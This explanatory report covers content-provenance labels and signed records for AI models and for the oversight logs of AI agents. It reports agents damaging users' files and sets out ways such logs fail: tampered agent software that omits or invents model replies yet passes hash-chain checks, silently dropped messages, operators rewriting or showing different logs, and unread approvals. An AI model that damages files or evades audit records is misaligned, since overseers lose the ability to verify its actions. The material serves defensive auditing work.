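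People who open a provenance record may still misunderstand it. In 2023, Feng and colleagues tested indicators similar to C2PA's and found that participants confused the credibility of the content with the credibility of its provenance record. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, was one of the researchers, so people close to the standard have known about this confusion for years.

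In interviews by Ide and colleagues, visually impaired participants struggled to use visual indicators of AI content, largely because the indicators were poorly or inconsistently designed.

People evidently also rely on labels they don't fully trust. Among participants who saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed AI images without a label, and 49% thought some human-made images had been labelled by mistake. Neither error had occurred, although the wording of the questions may have prompted these answers. Across both groups that saw labels, 58% thought the labels had influenced their decisions at least a little, and about three-quarters wanted them on real platforms.

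### What better displays could change

Defenders of provenance argue that much of the harm comes from using labels to answer the wrong question. Paquin (2025), who contributed to Microsoft's study of these methods, writes that "AI or not" isn't the most important question, since ordinary editing tools now include AI by default. He would rather people asked where a file came from, who generated it and how, and what happened to it afterwards. A display showing that information might have prevented some of the errors in the labelling experiment, because viewers could have compared a label such as "Photograph from 2019, signed by a news agency" with the caption.

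Young and colleagues want C2PA to promote display standards based on user research, so that a credential looks and means the same on every platform. Where laws require a visible mark, they recommend a single design that people around the world interpret the same way, and they want its designers to expect attacks.

Wording and design make some difference. Gamage and colleagues found that all ten AI labels they compared led people to believe that AI had made or edited the content, but that trust in the label depended on its design. None changed how much people engaged with the posts. Meta replaced "Made with AI" with "AI Info" after users complained that it had flagged their real photographs. The new wording is less likely to be wrong, but it gives the viewer less information.

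Another option is to mark genuine material, as YouTube does with its "captured with a camera" notice. Höltervennhoff and colleagues favour exploring this because people already doubt true news too readily. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) also cites arguments that positive provenance cues may build trust more effectively than disclosing AI use. But positive marks shift the risk from the second form of false assurance to the first, and a cue that people trust more does more damage when it is wrong. Buchanan's fake video received the YouTube notice, and a viewer could take the notice on a staged video as confirmation that the event was real.

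Nearly everyone recommends education as a remedy, but it may be the weakest one. Platforms should explain that an AI label doesn't indicate whether content is true. However, in one experiment, explaining the labelling policy did not eliminate the implied truth effect, even though participants had more reason to pay attention than people do on their phones.

### Did the promoters promise too much?

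The research organisation RAND published a commentary titled *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. The consultancy Rubinlake cites it in *Digital Provenance*, an assessment of the field, as a warning against promising more security than provenance systems can deliver.

C2PA's defenders can point out that its own documents rule out judging whether provenance data are true. A researcher at a forensics company writes in GetReal Security's *Today’s Fight Against Malicious Digital Media* that the people leading the effort will readily admit that credentials don't eliminate the threat from deepfakes. Official endorsements can also stop short of a guarantee. A January 2025 information sheet from the US Department of Defense presents Content Credentials as one avenue for "preventing further erosion of trust in media".

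Other statements, such as Bores's "solvable problem," are harder to defend. The title of SC Media's column *How C2PA can safeguard the truth from digital manipulation* promises something the standard doesn't attempt, although the column also warns that "verified" marks can attract undue trust. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* cites a three-minute Adobe video from 2025 as an example of misleading promotion. It asks C2PA's supporters to state the standard's limits more clearly in public, and warns that premature adoption could make misinformation worse.

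C2PA's own language can also be misunderstood. In its white paper, C2PA says the specifications aim to tackle "the extraordinary challenge of trusting media", but it defines provenance as facts about a file's history, which are only part of what a person needs to trust media. Kaye and Dixon report that some people who have implemented or evaluated C2PA think its goals have changed as its supporters tried to solve more problems. A claim that was fair for the original purpose may be too strong for the later ones.

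Much of the promotion therefore does overpromise, though the specification mostly doesn't. The disclaimers are in technical documents that hardly any viewer will read, whereas viewers do see the badge and the word "authenticity." Since 2023, the companies behind the standard have had evidence that people mistake a credible record for credible content, so they can't blame that mistake entirely on viewers.

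C2PA already certifies validators, so it could require them to show a short explanation beside every successful check, for example that the BBC signed this video and that nobody has changed the protected parts since. Before making the wording compulsory, C2PA should test whether ordinary users who see it believe false captions less often.

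## Can signed records support trust in AI text, models and oversight logs?

Companies and standards bodies now apply the same hashes and signatures to documents, AI models and the logs people use to check what an AI system did. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) imagines a firm whose AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

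Someone who receives a damaging email from this firm might need several kinds of record to investigate it. A mark in the attached document can help show which system wrote the document. A signature on the model's files and a report from the server's hardware can help show which model was running. They need a log to find out what the agent sent and who approved it.

### Marks in an office document

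Microsoft (2026) describes three layers of marking for text from its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and from its Office programs.

| Layer | Where it sits | What it shows | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credential | Signed metadata in a file that Copilot created | AI generated this file, and nobody has altered the protected parts since | Editing the document, alone or with others |
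| Office provenance marker | An identifier stored inside the file | Somebody created or edited the file, or part of it, with AI assistance | Converting the file, or saving it in a program that drops the metadata |
| Text watermark | The choice of words | A particular company's model probably generated the text | Rewriting |

The Content Credential is the strongest evidence, but it may disappear once a colleague changes a sentence, because C2PA's standard doesn't yet support Office's continuous editing by several people. The Office marker survives such edits but shows much less, and Microsoft mentions a digital signature only for the Content Credential. If Office adds the marker to most documents that people edit with AI features available, readers will learn little from finding it.

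If a lawyer asks Copilot for a draft and rewrites half of it, the credential may be lost, but the marker remains and the watermark may still be readable in the unchanged half. Microsoft acknowledges that none of the three records who wrote which paragraph or who is responsible for publishing the document.

A plain-text email has no separate place for metadata, but C2PA has defined a way to attach a signed record, called a manifest. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains that the method turns each byte of the manifest into one of 256 invisible characters from Unicode, the standard for encoding text. A 10-kilobyte manifest would add about 10,000 of these characters to the email. They stay with the text when somebody copies all of it. If somebody copies only one paragraph, either the characters stay behind or the hash in the manifest no longer matches the text.

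Constable and Hadley write that this use breaks Unicode's rules for these characters. The Unicode Consortium's technical committee discussed the method's fragility and security and recommended a formal liaison with C2PA. According to the documentation for the software library *c2pa_unstructured_text*, C2PA reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible. Web pages and source code have their own methods.

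### Signing a model's files

An AI model's files mostly contain the numbers set during training. People who download a model may want to know that nobody has tampered with it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the usual solution. Software hashes every file and lists the file names and hashes, and the publisher signs the list.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has turned this into a common specification. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The chipmaker Nvidia has used the specification since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has also integrated it.

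C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* proposes a record that covers more of a model's history. In one example, a model that outlines brain tumours in scans has a Content Credential that lists three ingredients, each with a hash: a file describing the model's structure, a file with its parameters, and the training data. A developer who trains the model further would create a new credential with the original model and the new data as ingredients. Each outlined scan could then have a credential that lists the model, so a hospital could trace the scan back to the training data.

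Both kinds of signature show that whoever held the publisher's key signed exactly these files, but not that the model is safe or accurate. If somebody had slipped harmful examples into the training data before the publisher hashed it, every hash would still match. C2PA's guidance therefore goes too far when it describes a model trained on protected data and software as ready to make "secure predictions". The hospital also has to trust the publisher's claim that this dataset produced this model. It could check the claim only by repeating the training, and even that might not settle it.

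### Checking which model is running

Most people use AI models on a company's servers and never receive the files. A signature on the files can't show them that the server has loaded that model and not an older or cheaper one. Attestation, which the Pixel 10 uses to show what software it started, is meant to fill this gap. For a hosted model, it can work roughly like this:

1. The company publishes the hashes of its model and of the software that runs it.
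2. When the server starts, a protected part of its processor hashes the software and the model that it loads.
3. The user's device sends a new random number. The processor signs this number together with the hashes, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The user's device checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the hashes with the published ones.
5. The server signs its answer with a key named in the report, which ties the answer to that software and model.

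The user then has good evidence that the published model produced the answer, but has to trust the chip's maker and the software that the chip measured. If approved software has a flaw, its hash still matches, much as compromised Pixel phones could still pass Google's checks. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) also warn in *Agent Flight Recorder* that an attacker could steal an attestation key or exploit a weakness in a part of the system that the hardware doesn't measure.

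Even a perfect attestation of the model would cover only part of the firm's email agent, because the same model can behave differently with other instructions or tools. To confirm that the firm is using the agent it documented, Zhao would also want each run's record to identify the tools and controls in force, including the approval step. A model attestation could show which model wrote the damaging email without showing that the firm had switched that step off.

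### How a hash chain protects a log

Suppose the firm's software keeps a log with one entry for each approval, giving the reviewer, the recipient, the attachment's hash and the time. If the software just signs each entry separately, nobody without the key can alter an entry, but somebody can delete one without affecting the rest. A hash chain links the entries so that a deletion becomes visible:

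```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
```

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the log stores each result beside its entry. If somebody changes or deletes entry 2, the stored value of h3 no longer matches the value an auditor calculates.

The hash chain is weakest at its end, because no later hash depends on the last entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Checking the chain alone detected the changes at the first nine positions but not at the last.

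Someone who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recalculate every hash after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, notes that this can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere. To protect privacy, the design erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so an auditor can still check the chain after the firm has deleted a client's personal data.

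Hash chains take very little computing time. In tests of its own software, *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or about 0.022 milliseconds per event. That was 93 times slower than adding the events to an unprotected list, but a single step by an AI model typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

### Merkle trees and transparency logs

An auditor who wants to connect one early approval to the latest hash in a chain has to process everything in between. In a log of a million entries, that could mean nearly a million calculations and disclosing a great deal about other emails. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash, called the root, is left:

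```
                       root
                   H(H12, H34)
                  /           \
             H12               H34
          H(H1, H2)         H(H3, H4)
          /      \          /      \
        H1        H2      H3        H4
        |         |       |         |
     entry 1   entry 2  entry 3   entry 4
```

To prove that entry 3 is in this log, the firm gives the auditor the entry and two hashes, H4 and H12. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, and combines that with H12. If the result matches the root the firm signed, entry 3 is in the log. The auditor learns nothing about what the other entries contain.

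These extra hashes are called an inclusion proof. The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels can hold 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. For a billion entries, it would be 960 bytes.

The operator of a transparency log keeps adding entries to such a tree and regularly signs and publishes the new root. The operator also provides consistency proofs, which show that the new tree still contains every old entry in the same order. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same structure to the actions of AI agents on a computer.

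The operator can still leave events out of the log, and no proof can reveal an event that was never logged. An inclusion proof shows only that a given entry is in the log.

The operator can also show different versions of the log to different readers, which specialists call equivocation. For example, a regulator might see a version that includes a disputed email, while a client sees one that doesn't. Each version has a signed root and passes every check, so neither reader notices unless they compare roots.

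Outside witnesses make equivocation much harder. Each witness stores the last root it saw and countersigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. If readers accept a root only when at least k of n witnesses have countersigned it, two conflicting roots can both be accepted only if at least 2k − n witnesses sign both. With seven witnesses and a requirement of five, at least three would have to break the rules. Witnesses need to see only roots and proofs, which keeps the firm's emails confidential but also means witnesses can't tell whether an entry is false or missing.

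Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain for a similar purpose. Their recorder groups an agent's actions into batches and publishes one root for each batch. In their tests, readers could detect all ten forked logs when they had the published roots, but none without them. However, someone who takes over the system can still rewrite whatever it has recorded since the last published root.

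| | One entry changed later | Whole log rewritten | Readers shown different logs | Event never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Detected, except at the end | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Latest hash or root also kept by an outsider | Detected, up to that copy | Detected, up to that copy | Detected if readers use the same copy | Missed |
| Several witnesses countersign every root | Detected, up to the latest root | Detected, up to the latest root | Detected unless too many witnesses break the rules | Missed |

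The recorder took about 48 millionths of a second per event, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and stored 512 bytes per event. Publishing a root after every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine work measured on a test network with assumed fees. At one event a second, events could go unprotected for up to 100 seconds. Publishing every ten events would cut that to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23. Cost is therefore a weak reason to keep an agent's log in a form that its operator can silently rewrite.

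### A standard for registering signed statements

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a general design for transparency logs, developed in a project called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how an issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its published rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a signed proof that the statement is in the log, which anyone can check later without contacting the service.

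The design is for software suppliers, but it is described as working for other supply chains too. For example, an AI company could register a signed evaluation of a model. If the evaluation is confidential, the company can register just a hash of it. The service must log its own rules so that auditors can check whether it followed those in force at the time. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* shows that some companion documents were still unfinished in late 2026.

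Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves an issuer made a statement, but not that the statement is true. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others, so under the standard, readers should reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. The client can therefore insist on a receipt when the firm wants to rely on an approval, but this doesn't help the client find an email that nobody approved. Readers also can't assume that statements appear in the log in the order issuers signed them. In an approval log, it is crucial to know whether someone signed before or after an email went out.

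### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the July 2026 amendments, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The firm's email agent may not count as high-risk, since that depends on how it is used.

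The Act doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. Zhao points out that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A provider could perhaps comply with an ordinary database that its own staff can edit. Standards may add more detail. By September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

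### Testing the approval log

Zhao works through the firm's claim with records invented for teaching. The firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. Approvals go through a separate authorisation server, and each must include the recipient and the attachment's hash. An auditor has three records: the agent's log, the server's log of approvals and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

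| Email | Agent's log | Other records | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refers to an approval | The server and the gateway have the same recipient and attachment | Follows the policy |
| 2 | A user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window | The gateway delivered it, but the server has no approval | Breaks the policy |
| 3 | Refers to no approval | The server's log for that hour was lost | Undecidable |
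| 4 | No entry | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the server has no approval | Undecidable, because a person may have used the account |

The agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes verification. It still has no entry for the fourth email.

Zhao proves that no amount of checking the agent's log could close this gap. A month in which a person approved every email would produce the same signed log as an otherwise identical month with one more email, which nobody approved and the agent's software didn't record. A check that uses only this log must give the same result for both months, so if it confirms the firm's claim for the first, it also confirms it for the second, when the claim is false. Refuting the claim is easier, because one unapproved email is enough, provided that the server's log is complete.

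As with photographs, a signature can show that a log entry hasn't changed, but not that it was true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by modifying the software that runs an agent and writes its log. In 14 runs the modified software left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The software's hash chain passed verification all 28 times.

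Approvals raise a further problem because the log entry is supposed to be evidence of what a person thought. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that an entry recording Alice's approval doesn't identify what she approved. She may have seen one version of an attachment while the agent sent another. Zhao's policy solves this by including the attachment's hash in the approval.

A hash can't show that a person read what they approved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the software approve actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. An unaltered log of such approvals would still look like careful oversight. Zhao suggests that people approve a limited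 batch of actions at once, which at least reduces the number of prompts.

A missing log entry is harder to notice than a missing media credential. Someone looking at a photograph can see that it has no credential, but someone reading a log has nothing to look at where an entry is missing. Unlike most photographs, though, a log can be checked against other records, because an agent's actions usually leave traces elsewhere. For example, the mail gateway recorded the fourth email whether or not the agent's software did.

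### Comparing a log with a second record

Records can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left some of the model's messages out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. Everything in the records was true, but nothing in them indicated that messages were missing. The omissions occurred because the program accepts only one action at a time. It rejected replies that contained several actions and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

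Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. In one study, researchers altered 115 records in one place each. A panel of people marked 37% of the altered versions and 10% of the originals as altered. The AI model that best distinguished the two marked 49% of the altered versions and 5% of the originals.

The researchers kept a second record, outside the agent's software, of the messages it exchanged with the model and the programs it started. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 alterations. The comparison raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. The second record needed to be only slightly larger than the first, but the way the researchers stored it made it almost three times as large. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so agents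 that work for days might be harder to cover.

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three have logs designed to be append-only, but the frameworks write those logs themselves.

### Who holds the key?

A news agency signs a photograph to show that the picture is its own, but an oversight log is often signed by the firm whose conduct it records, which may have a reason to falsify the log. If the firm holds the signing key, it can rewrite last month's approvals and sign them again. The new log will pass verification unless an outsider has kept an earlier root hash to compare it with.

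Zhao treats the authorisation server and the mail gateway as independent because separate teams run them. That is reasonable when a manager wants to check the team responsible for the agent. A client suing the firm has less reason to accept that independence, because the same employer controls all three teams. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that an operator's own log can reveal tampering but still requires people to trust the operator.

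Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry a signature tying the reviewer to the specific action. If the reviewer keeps the signing key on her own security device, neither the agent's software nor her employer can easily create an approval in her name. The signature would still show only that somebody used her device.

The company that supplies the AI model can be a more independent source of records. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's stored copies of 708 exchanges with the model, and all of them matched their own record exactly. A firm that rents a model could use such copies to show that it hasn't rewritten its agent's history. But when an AI company runs its own model on its own servers, it is both supplier and operator, so this check doesn't add an independent party.

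Such a company could send each new root to a regulator or an outside auditor as soon as its software creates it. This would prevent the company from secretly rewriting the log later, but the company would still decide which events went into it. To find omissions, the auditor would need a second record of the most important actions, made by a gateway that those actions must pass through and the company can't alter. This record would give the auditor access to sensitive information, so Zhao advises that it contain only the details needed to check the claim.
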